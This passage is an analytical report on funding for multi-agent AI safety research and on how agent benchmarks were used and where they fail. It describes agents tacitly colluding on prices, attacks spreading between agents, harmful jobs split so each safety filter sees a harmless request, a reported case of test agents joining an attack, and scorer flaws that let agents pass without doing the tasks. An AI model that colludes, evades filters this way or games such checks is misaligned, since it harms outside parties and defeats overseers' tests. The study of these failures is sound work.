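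Neither cannery asked for this, and the agents never exchanged a message. If a tester had put one agent in a simulated market where the rival always offers £500, it would have learned to offer £500 too, because otherwise it would have bought nothing. The low price appears only when the rival can react. The canneries' records would not reveal much, because each would show an agent making ordinary offers in a public market.

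The example shows only that such agents have a reason to settle on a low price. Experiments are needed to find out how often LLM agents would do so.

Agents can also cause harm through what they pass to each other. The journalist Will Douglas Heaven reported that Rohin Shah, who directs safety research on advanced AI at Google DeepMind, sees a new class of risk in agents that work without human oversight and follow other agents' instructions. If one agent accepts a malicious instruction and forwards it to ten others, an attack could spread faster than people can follow. Someone could also split a harmful job between several agents so that each agent's safety filter checks only a harmless request.

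Capability evaluations have a similar problem. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, Schmidt Sciences' research agenda for the $10 million call, cites a Google DeepMind paper, *Distributional AGI Safety*. The paper considers whether highly capable AI could emerge from a network of specialised agents with different tools and data. If it does, testing each agent separately would underestimate what the network can do.

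### Foresight and the Cooperative AI Foundation

The Foresight Institute, a US nonprofit that supports emerging technologies, was already funding research on interacting agents in 2025. It gives about $5 million a year in AI safety grants for automated research and forecasting, security technology, multi-agent safety, and neurotechnology.

In security, Foresight wanted AI tools that find software flaws and help prove mathematically that critical programs work as intended. It also wanted computing infrastructure that outsiders can audit, and cryptography that protects private data. BountyBench measures the ability to find flaws, among other abilities, so Foresight was funding defensive uses of skills that other funders were testing as a danger.

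For its multi-agent area, the Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals: Multi-Agent Security* asked for agents that negotiate mutually beneficial deals, AI tools that help groups of people make decisions, and ways to prevent collusion and manipulation. Grants typically ranged from $10,000 to over $300,000. Foresight reviewed applications every quarter and aimed to decide within eight weeks. Companies could apply if they explained why they needed a grant.

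One project that Foresight had already funded developed ways to detect collusion in large populations of agents from limited observations of their actions. A regulator of the apple market would need something like this, because it could see the offers but not the reasons for them. Another project built games for training agents in complex social situations. Foresight said the games would support research on capabilities as well as safety, so this grant carried some of the risk of speeding up AI that people had raised about the 2023 benchmark call.

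Foresight described the deals it wanted agents to find as "Pareto-preferred". Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The £400 price meets this definition if only the canneries are counted, but not if the growers are counted too. The developer of a negotiating agent therefore has to decide whose interests it should consider. Foresight gave priority to systems that protect vulnerable participants, which could help if the designers treat people like the growers as participants.

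The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation involving AI, has funded people earlier in their careers through a PhD fellowship, which first took applications in 2024. In the 2026 round, the highest-ranked students could receive up to $40,000 a year towards living expenses for up to three years, according to the foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*.

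The Cooperative AI Foundation has since made its PhD fellowship less generous. The *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* offers no money for tuition or living costs. Fellows get $7,000 a year for computing and conferences, $600 for wellbeing and productivity, and small grants for equipment. Because the $7,000 also has to cover travel, it is unlikely to pay for long experiments with hundreds of agents running on leading models.

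### ARIA's Scaling Trust programme

ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) described a programme to build tools that let agents deal securely with strangers' agents while respecting their users' wishes. Suppose a grower wants her agent to sell apples without revealing that she would accept £420 a tonne. ARIA's plan has four parts:

1. A tool for gathering requirements turns the grower's wish into a precise security policy.
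2. A negotiating tool looks for terms that satisfy both her policy and the buyer's.
3. A "security reasoner" designs the procedure for the deal. It might use cryptography to check whether the grower's minimum is below the buyer's maximum without revealing either figure.
4. A reporting tool produces a short statement that convinces both sides that the agents followed the procedure.

ARIA offered £200,000 to £2 million for projects that build these tools, and £100,000 to £3 million for basic research. It planned to spend £2 million to £3 million on each of three new research centres. Grantees must release their software under open-source licences, because ARIA expects that others would not adopt proprietary tools.

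ARIA will test the tools in the Arena, a physical space in the UK where agents run organisations in a small economy. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, the agents will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will try to run successful organisations, while red teams earn rewards for demonstrating weaknesses. The initial prize pool is £8 million, which includes £250,000 a quarter and a £1 million grand prize each season. Winners must open-source their agents to collect the money.

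The Arena could reveal problems that WebArena cannot, because its agents will react to one another. In February 2026 ARIA planned to score agents mainly on whether they completed their task and respected their user's security policy. This leaves a gap, because the canneries' agents could do well on both measures at £400 a tonne. The growers' agents would score badly, which might alert the organisers, but the canneries' agents would still rank near the top. Better tools for making binding agreements could make the problem worse, since the canneries' agents could use them to commit to the low price.

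ARIA had planned to open the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects it to open in early 2027. ARIA is building the Arena with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design. It had advertised a contract for the work lasting up to three years and worth up to £10 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA: Scaling Trust Arena*.

ARIA had expected to fund four to six tooling teams in the first round. ARIA's *Funded projects* names seven but does not give the size of their grants:

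- Martin Kleppmann at the University of Cambridge and Martin Pompéry at the SINE Foundation lead a centre for cryptographic trust infrastructure.
- Tariq Elahi at the University of Edinburgh is working on a security reasoner.
- The RDI Foundation is developing and testing agents that take apart, audit and verify cryptographic protocols.
- Samuele Marro at the Institute for Decentralized AI is automating the design of rules for interactions between agents.
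- Amanda Prorok's team at Cambridge is embedding watermarks in robots' movements.
- Matta, led by Sebastian Pattinson and Douglas Brion, is working on manufacturing data that other teams can use.
- Davide Crapis at Multiscalar Intelligence leads Project HAMMER.

The first group included only two theory teams. Among other questions, they are studying whether a model can learn to produce a proof with its answer, so that another agent can check the answer without trusting the model. ARIA now accepts applications for tools and theory year-round, with the next cutoff on 31 October 2026, and is still offering to fund the three research centres.

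ARIA had planned to sign the first grants by 12 June 2026, so these teams have had little time to produce results. Some shorter exploratory studies finished earlier. ARIA funded them between December 2025 and February 2026 to help it design the programme. In one of them, Marro, Angelo Huang and Emanuele La Malfa studied whether LLM agents that do not trust each other can design rules for an interaction, agree on them and then follow them. In *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Marro compared this with the contracts that companies sign when they don't trust each other. An agent could be good at one step and bad at another, for example by negotiating a fair contract and then breaking it, so a single overall score would hide these differences.

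Marro's institute also has a grant from the AI Safety Fund. Kleppmann, too, carried out one of ARIA's exploratory studies before winning a larger award.

### The $10 million call

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation set up by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, manages the call. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supports it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* describes grants of up to $300,000 for exploratory work and pilot studies, and of $300,000 to $1 million for more ambitious projects. Projects can last one or two years. The budget would cover ten grants of $1 million or 33 of $300,000.

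Universities and nonprofits anywhere in the world could apply. Companies could take part but not lead a project, and independent researchers needed a nonprofit to manage their award. Schmidt Sciences caps overheads at 10% on the projects it funds. It normally pays for one year at a time and reviews progress before deciding on the next, which makes it harder to hire someone for two years. It will consider paying in advance if a university needs all the money before it can hire.

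#### What the funders want to know

The research agenda has four areas. The funders emphasize testbeds most, because results in the other areas are hard to compare without realistic shared environments. They want to study populations of agents that run on leading models, have tools and memory, and interact over long periods.

Such experiments could be expensive. If an agent cost $5 a day to run, 1,000 agents would cost $150,000 a month, half the maximum for an exploratory grant. The funders suggest using smaller models trained to imitate the leading ones. But a small model might imitate a leading model's individual answers well and still react differently to a rival over a 20-week season, so researchers would need to check that the small models also reproduce the group's behaviour.

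All the proposals also had the same deadline, so most of the new testbeds will not exist when the other projects start. The funders encourage teams in other areas to work with the testbed builders and to request the environments they need, but a one-year project could still lose much of its time waiting for a testbed.

The second area, the science of agent networks, covers how a group's behaviour depends on its size, its members and the connections between them. Researchers might find that agents for two buyers settle on a low price but agents for twenty do not, or that behaviour changes abruptly at some number in between. The funders also want a workable definition of a "collective agent", a group with goals or abilities that nobody could predict by studying its members separately. Some existing definitions require far more observations and experiments than anyone could carry out.

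Work on agent infrastructure covers identity, reputation and commitments. Methods designed for people may fail because an operator can copy, alter or delete an agent. For example, a reputation system offers no protection if an agent with a bad record can return under a new name. The funders want researchers to test and strengthen existing systems because they think replacing widely used ones is less likely to succeed.

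The last area, oversight and control, includes detecting collusion, tracing a failure to the agents that caused it, and slowing or stopping a population that has become unstable. The operator of the apple market could hide individual offers to make it harder for the agents to copy each other. But an agent that suddenly bought nothing could still guess that a rival had outbid it, so the researchers would have to test whether hiding the offers worked.

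#### What they excluded

The funders excluded solutions that depend on one party controlling all the agents. A company can read the records of its own agents and switch them off, but nobody can do this for every agent when they have different owners. The funders also excluded research on the safety of individual agents, including defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, although research on how an attack spreads between agents is eligible.

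Work mainly meant to make agents more capable is ineligible, even if it makes them better at cooperating. This rule is stricter than Foresight's. AI tools that help people cooperate with each other, which Foresight wanted, are also out of scope.

Excluding "toy systems" would rule out the apple market as described above, unless the applicant could credibly extend the results to agents that use language, tools and memory in a realistic setting. The drawback is that a small team with a good theoretical idea also needs the engineering to test it on realistic agents.

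#### Who pays, and the state of the call

Each award will come from one or more of the funders, which may add their own conditions, so a team studying a weakness in Google's systems could receive its money from Google DeepMind. The AI Safety Fund promised that criticism of its funders would not rule out a grant, but the published selection criteria for this call include no such promise. Applicants have some alternatives to company money because the funders include a charity and a UK government agency, but the funders have not published how much each is contributing.

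Applications closed on 8 August 2026, although the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* had given the date as 9 August. The funders plan to announce awards in the autumn. As of early September, Schmidt Sciences had listed none on the call's page.

METR later found that in July 2026, while the call was open, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. In September, Schmidt Sciences still listed the four research areas announced in June and did not mention the attack. None of the funders appears to have cited it as a reason to change its plans.

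### Would companies do this work anyway?

Companies have good commercial reasons to make interactions between agents safe. A shop whose agent accepts fake orders loses money, and a bank that cannot tell a customer's agent from a thief's will lose customers to banks that can. Companies also have records of how agents behave in real use and far more money than a university team with a $1 million grant. If they are going to solve these problems anyway, philanthropic money would only subsidise their products.

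The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* accepts that market forces will address some multi-agent safety problems but expects others to "fall through the gaps". One selection criterion is therefore "philanthropic fit", for which reviewers ask whether a failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes companies unlikely to solve the problem. The funders also will not pay for commercial product development.

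Their answer is convincing for collusion. Both canneries profit from the low price, so neither has a commercial reason to pay for research that would end it. The growers do, but each loses only a small part of the £10,000 a week and would gain from the research even if others paid for it. Companies have a similarly weak incentive to prevent failures that spread through many companies' agents, because a company that makes its own agents safer pays the whole cost while others share the benefit.

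The case for grants is weaker for research on agent identity, since banks and shops want to know whose agent they are dealing with. The funders argue that this research is needed early. According to Schmidt Sciences, the developers of protocols such as A2A, which Google introduced in 2025 so that agents could communicate, tend to put usefulness before security. Once many companies use a protocol, it is hard for any one of them to switch to a safer one, and finding a flaw early could save them from having to. But Google could also pay for that research from its commercial budget, so applicants should have to explain what an independent team would add. One good answer is that the team could publish flaws that affect several companies, including those that Google would rather fix quietly.

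ARIA relies more on the market. It lets companies lead projects, plans to fund industry trials, and hopes demand will keep the tools improving after the programme ends. One of its measures of success is how many outside organisations adopt the tools. Adoption will show whether the tools are useful to the people who deploy agents, but not whether those agents treat outsiders such as the growers fairly.

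## How the funded work was used and what the calls changed

ARIA measures success by whether outside organisations adopt the work. Some benchmarks from the November 2023 call would do well by that measure, because governments and AI companies have used them to test new models. It is much harder to tell whether a score changed what anyone did, or whether the benchmarks would exist without the call.

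### Government tests before release

Coefficient Giving says that testers used the funded benchmarks LAB-Bench and Cybench on models before release, and have used other tasks in private. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) ran both benchmarks in late 2024, in joint exercises with UK AISI on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

In the Claude exercise, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) compared the model's scores on five of LAB-Bench's eight question sets with those of PhD-level experts. The experts had used software tools for the questions on cloning and on DNA and protein sequences, so US AISI gave the model a Python interpreter with biology packages for those two sets. This made the two sets closer to the agent tests that Open Philanthropy had asked for. The model did slightly better than the experts on sequences, about as well on reading tables, and significantly worse on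 cloning, laboratory protocols and figures. Without the tools, it also scored well below the experts on sequences.

On Cybench, the model had ten attempts at each challenge and solved 32.5% of them at least once. The best of three models already available to the public solved 35%, but the difference was smaller than the measurement error. This comparison is useful to a government because it suggests the new model would add little to the hacking ability people could already buy.

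The results for o1 were less clear. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that o1 solved 45% of Cybench's challenges within ten attempts, while the best older model solved 35%. o1 solved every challenge that any older model had solved, plus three more cryptography challenges. Specialists from US AISI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA read records of the runs and gave opinions on how hard and realistic the challenges were.

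UK AISI used its own set of 47 hacking challenges, 32 of them private, and did not find the same improvement. At the lowest skill level it tested, o1 solved 79% of the challenges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 90%. UK AISI considered most differences between the two models to be within the margin of error. o1's extra successes on Cybench were all in breaking ciphers, so a minister who saw only the Cybench result might have mistakenly concluded that o1 was better at hacking in general.

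### Developers' own reports

Funded benchmarks also appeared in AI companies' reports on their models. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lists 78 benchmarks that eight leading developers used between January 2024 and March 2025. In its system card for o1, OpenAI used one of these, ProtocolQA, which is the part of LAB-Bench on laboratory protocols.

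Zhu and colleagues also picked out 17 popular agent benchmarks, using developers' publications and award-winning papers. Cybench is the only one with a known grant from the 2023 call. The others include GAIA and WebArena, which date from 2023, and several programming tests. But most of the developers' publications are launch announcements, where companies advertise a model's useful abilities. The selection therefore probably understates how often developers used tests of dangerous abilities, which they tend to report in system cards.

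Cybench was a regular part of Anthropic's testing by 2026. *Section 3*, a set of online notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists scores of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Sonnet 4.6, and 100% for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. AI World quoted the Opus 4.6 system card, in which Anthropic judged Cybench "no longer useful for tracking capability progression". Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview on CyberGym, a much larger benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which an agent reproduces specific flaws in real open-source software.

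OpenAI reported results on CVE-Bench, so developers have used at least three benchmarks that received money from the 2023 call in their own tests. UK AISI published Mythos Preview's results on simulated networks and on AISI's own capture-the-flag tasks, including expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025.

### Effects on decisions

US AISI and UK AISI shared their findings with Anthropic before it released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The institutes did not report that Anthropic delayed the model or added a safeguard as a result.

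They also warned readers of both technical reports not to treat the results as indicating whether a model was safe or appropriate to release. They had access to each model for only a limited time, and they expected users to find techniques that would improve its performance. Their warning makes it hard to present LAB-Bench or Cybench as a test that either model had to pass.

Anthropic or OpenAI may still have considered the scores in private. Better evidence of influence would be a policy that named a score in advance and a safeguard that the company added when a model reached that score. A low score could also influence a company by giving it a reason not to add safeguards. Cybench could provide such a reason in 2024, when the best models failed more than half of its challenges, but by 2026 it could no longer do so for Anthropic's leading models.

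The clearest documented effect was on the funder's own plans. In its 2025 evaluation call, the funder asked for harder tests partly because some benchmarks were at or near saturation. It cited LAB-Bench as an example because the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten experts in two of five categories. The example was weak, since the model was still far behind experts in the other three and the benchmark could still measure improvement.

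US AISI drew a different lesson from LAB-Bench: once a model reaches expert level on multiple-choice questions, testers should study whether it helps people do better at practical laboratory work. Here too, the scores affected what people wanted to test next, which is easier to document than an effect on a model's release.

### What might have existed anyway

The dates of the grants help to show which benchmarks the 2023 call could have caused.

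| Benchmark | Grant awarded | Benchmark available | Evidence on saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench | March 2024 | By October 2024 | A model matched or beat experts in two of five categories in October 2024 |
| Cybench | July 2024 | August 2024 | Anthropic called it saturated in February 2026 |
| CVE-Bench | January 2024 | March 2025 | OpenAI was reporting 90% by February 2026 |
| BountyBench | July 2024 | May 2025 | The best agent found 12.5% of the flaws in 2025 |

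Cybench and LAB-Bench have the best record of government use, but they are the weakest evidence that the grants led to new work. Percy Liang's group must have built most of Cybench before its award. FutureHouse had at most seven months between its award and the government's use of LAB-Bench to write nearly 2,000 public questions and collect answers from experts, so it may well have started before the award. The call had been open since November 2023 and could have encouraged either group before it received any money, but the dates alone are not enough to establish that it did.

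CVE-Bench and BountyBench are more likely to have resulted from the call, since they came out well after the awards. But CVE-Bench, from Daniel Kang's group, had a second funder, and both groups might have found other funding for the same idea, perhaps later or on a smaller scale.

Several grants went to people who were already building leading benchmarks. Karthik Narasimhan had co-written SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix reported problems in real software, before he received his grant for a software engineering benchmark. Graham Neubig had co-written WebArena. They would probably have kept building agent tests without the call, but it may have changed what they tested. The strongest sign of this is TheAgentCompany, a benchmark from Neubig's university whose subtitle echoes the call.

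Influential tests also came from outside the call. METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is roughly how long people take to do the tasks that the agent can complete half the time. The 2023 call could not have funded the tasks METR uses for this, because of Ajeya Cotra's conflict of interest. OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer programs and websites, and Terminal-Bench, which tests them at a command line, are not among the 20 projects traced to the call. They could still have received money from it, because grant notices don't account for about $5.4 million of the call's spending.

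OSWorld became part of developers' routine testing. OpenAI used it when introducing its Computer-Using Agent, and Anthropic used a version called OSWorld-Verified in the system card where it declared Cybench saturated. Companies have a commercial reason to want such tests, because customers will pay for an agent that can use a computer well, but they have less reason to publish tests of how well their agents can attack computers.

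Governments also had alternatives to Cybench for testing hacking ability. UK AISI's 47 challenges included 15 from a public competition, and US AISI could have drawn on similar contests. To test AI development ability, US AISI used MLAgentBench, which predates the call. Without Cybench, the institutes would still have tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hacking ability, but with fewer public tasks that outsiders could check.

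The call therefore probably did more for public tests of dangerous abilities than for agent benchmarks in general. It is the most likely explanation for part of the hacking work, which received 40% of the traced money.

### Errors in agent benchmarks

A benchmark can be inaccurate even if governments and companies use it. Kang's group and collaborators from universities, companies and UK AISI examined this problem in the 2025 study that also listed developers' benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues distinguished two kinds of validity, and a score can mislead if the benchmark lacks either. A benchmark has task validity if agents can solve a task when, and only when, they have the ability it is meant to measure. It has outcome validity if the scorer passes every successful attempt and no others.

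The Agentic Benchmark Checklist is based on these ideas. Developers use it to check, for example, that an agent can't read the answers, that leftovers from one task don't affect the next, and that every task has a solution. The scoring checks depend on the type of task. A scorer that looks for a correct phrase in an agent's answer must not pass an agent that lists every possible answer, and developers who use another model as a judge need evidence that it is accurate. A third part of the checklist covers how developers report results and disclose known weaknesses.

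Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The errors they measured were often as large as the differences between competing models:

- In τ-bench, an agent deals with customers of an airline or a shop. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change, and the agent passes if it leaves the booking alone. An agent that did nothing at all passed 38% of the airline tasks, beating an agent that used GPT-4o.
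- SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive. An agent could overwrite them without the password and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.
- In KernelBench, agents write fast code for graphics processors. The scorer varied the numbers in its test data but not their arrangement, and overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.
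- In OSWorld, changes to real websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section. This lowered one leading agent's score on the section by 28 percentage points.

WebArena had a smaller error of between 1.4% and 5.2%, partly because its scorer ignored irrelevant material in answers.

CVE-Bench, which Kang's group had built with Open Philanthropy money, also had serious errors. In one kind of SQL injection, an attacker tells a database to pause if a guess about its contents is right, then times the reply. The scorer checked only whether the pause command appeared in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query. Another test required the agent to make a website contact a forbidden server, but the agent could pass by contacting the server directly. According to Zhu and colleagues, revising the benchmark removed a 33-percentage-point overestimate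 of agents' performance.

If OpenAI's 90% score on the first version of CVE-Bench was inflated by 33 percentage points, the correct score would be about 57%. This is only an illustration, because the error depends on which attacks an agent tries. The best agents of March 2025 scored less than 33% in total, so their scores cannot have been inflated by that much. A more capable agent might find the shortcuts more often, and the flaws would then also exaggerate progress between models.

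Cybench did much better, passing every check on task and outcome validity and failing only four on reporting: it had no protection against models learning the solutions, no plan for updates, no measure of statistical significance, and no results for a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. But two of its creators, Andy Zhang and Percy Liang, co-authored the study. US AISI had also fixed bugs in some of Cybench's challenges before using them in 2024, so the perfect validity score probably overstates the original version's validity.

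The study covers too few funded benchmarks to show whether they are better or worse than others. Zhu and colleagues chose the ten benchmarks for popularity and variety, and included none of the funded tests of office work or biology. The study can still help funders decide what kind of benchmark to request. Open Philanthropy said in 2023 that it would give up some rigour for realism, and realistic features such as live websites and shared file systems caused several of these errors. Open Philanthropy was therefore sensible to require scientific rigour in the 2025 evaluation call.

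A funder could also require grantees to test an agent that does nothing, which would cost very little. Open Philanthropy already asked grantees to report results for a baseline agent. If τ-bench's developers had also tested a do-nothing agent, they could have discovered the airline problem before anyone relied on the scores. Open Philanthropy helped pay for both CVE-Bench and the study that found its flaws.

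### The money and experts' priorities

An accurate benchmark can still measure something of little importance. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) asked researchers to rate the importance and tractability of 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. Respondents rated importance from 1 to 5 by how far they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. They rated tractability by whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The survey ranked the areas by multiplying the two average ratings.

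The table compares some of the highest-ranked areas with the calls that covered them.

| Research area | Rank | Ratings of importance | Related calls and grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting new abilities as models grow | 1 | 3 | Open Philanthropy's 2025 evaluation call |
| Tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 2 | 3 | Two projects in the AI Safety Fund's first round |
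| Tests of deception, scheming and persuasion | 3 | 4 | Open Philanthropy's two 2025 calls |
| Monitoring of LLM agents | 4 | 9 | OpenAI's 2023 programme and the AI Safety Fund |
| Tests of hacking ability | 5 | 4 | $7.9 million from the 2023 benchmark call |
| Measuring systems of many agents | 7 | 7 | The $10 million call of 2026 |
| Security of systems of many agents | 8 | 7 | ARIA's £49.8 million programme |

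The 2023 benchmark call only partly matches the survey. Hacking ranked fifth, but 47% of the traced money went to testing whether agents can do research, and none of the 15 highest-ranked areas was about that. Office work would probably not have ranked high in a survey about severe harm. The survey is an incomplete test of Open Philanthropy's choices, because Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether agents would soon transform the economy as well as whether they would be dangerous.

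Later calls fit the ranking better. O'Brien and colleagues collected survey responses between December 2024 and March 2025, and recommended that funders pay for independent tests of dangerous abilities, tools for overseeing AI, and shared environments for experiments with many agents. The $10 million call that opened in June 2026 put the most emphasis on such environments. Given the timing, the survey could have influenced the funders, but they may have reached the same view independently.

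The ranking is fragile. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, and only 53 rated at least one area. They left out 29 areas because too few people had rated them, and many of the rest had only three or four ratings. If one of the four people who rated the importance of hacking tests had scored it two points lower, the area would have fallen from fifth to about fourteenth.

Respondents also chose which areas to rate, and the survey team encouraged them to stick to subjects they knew. This drew on their expertise, but people may overrate their own field, especially when asked whether it deserves another $10 million. Because the responses were anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues could not check for this bias.

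Respondents rated some problems as important but gave them low scores for tractability. Access control, which limits who can reach an AI system and what they can do with it, averaged 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. Protecting the supply chain for AI software and hardware also had a large gap between the two scores. Respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much in either area, so grants of the size offered in most of these calls may be a poor way to address either problem.

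The survey gives firmer support to research on how to evaluate AI systems. Fourteen people rated its importance, averaging 4.14, and fifteen rated its tractability, averaging 4.2, with unusually little disagreement. The study of benchmark errors is an example of this research, and Open Philanthropy requested more such work in its 2025 evaluation call.
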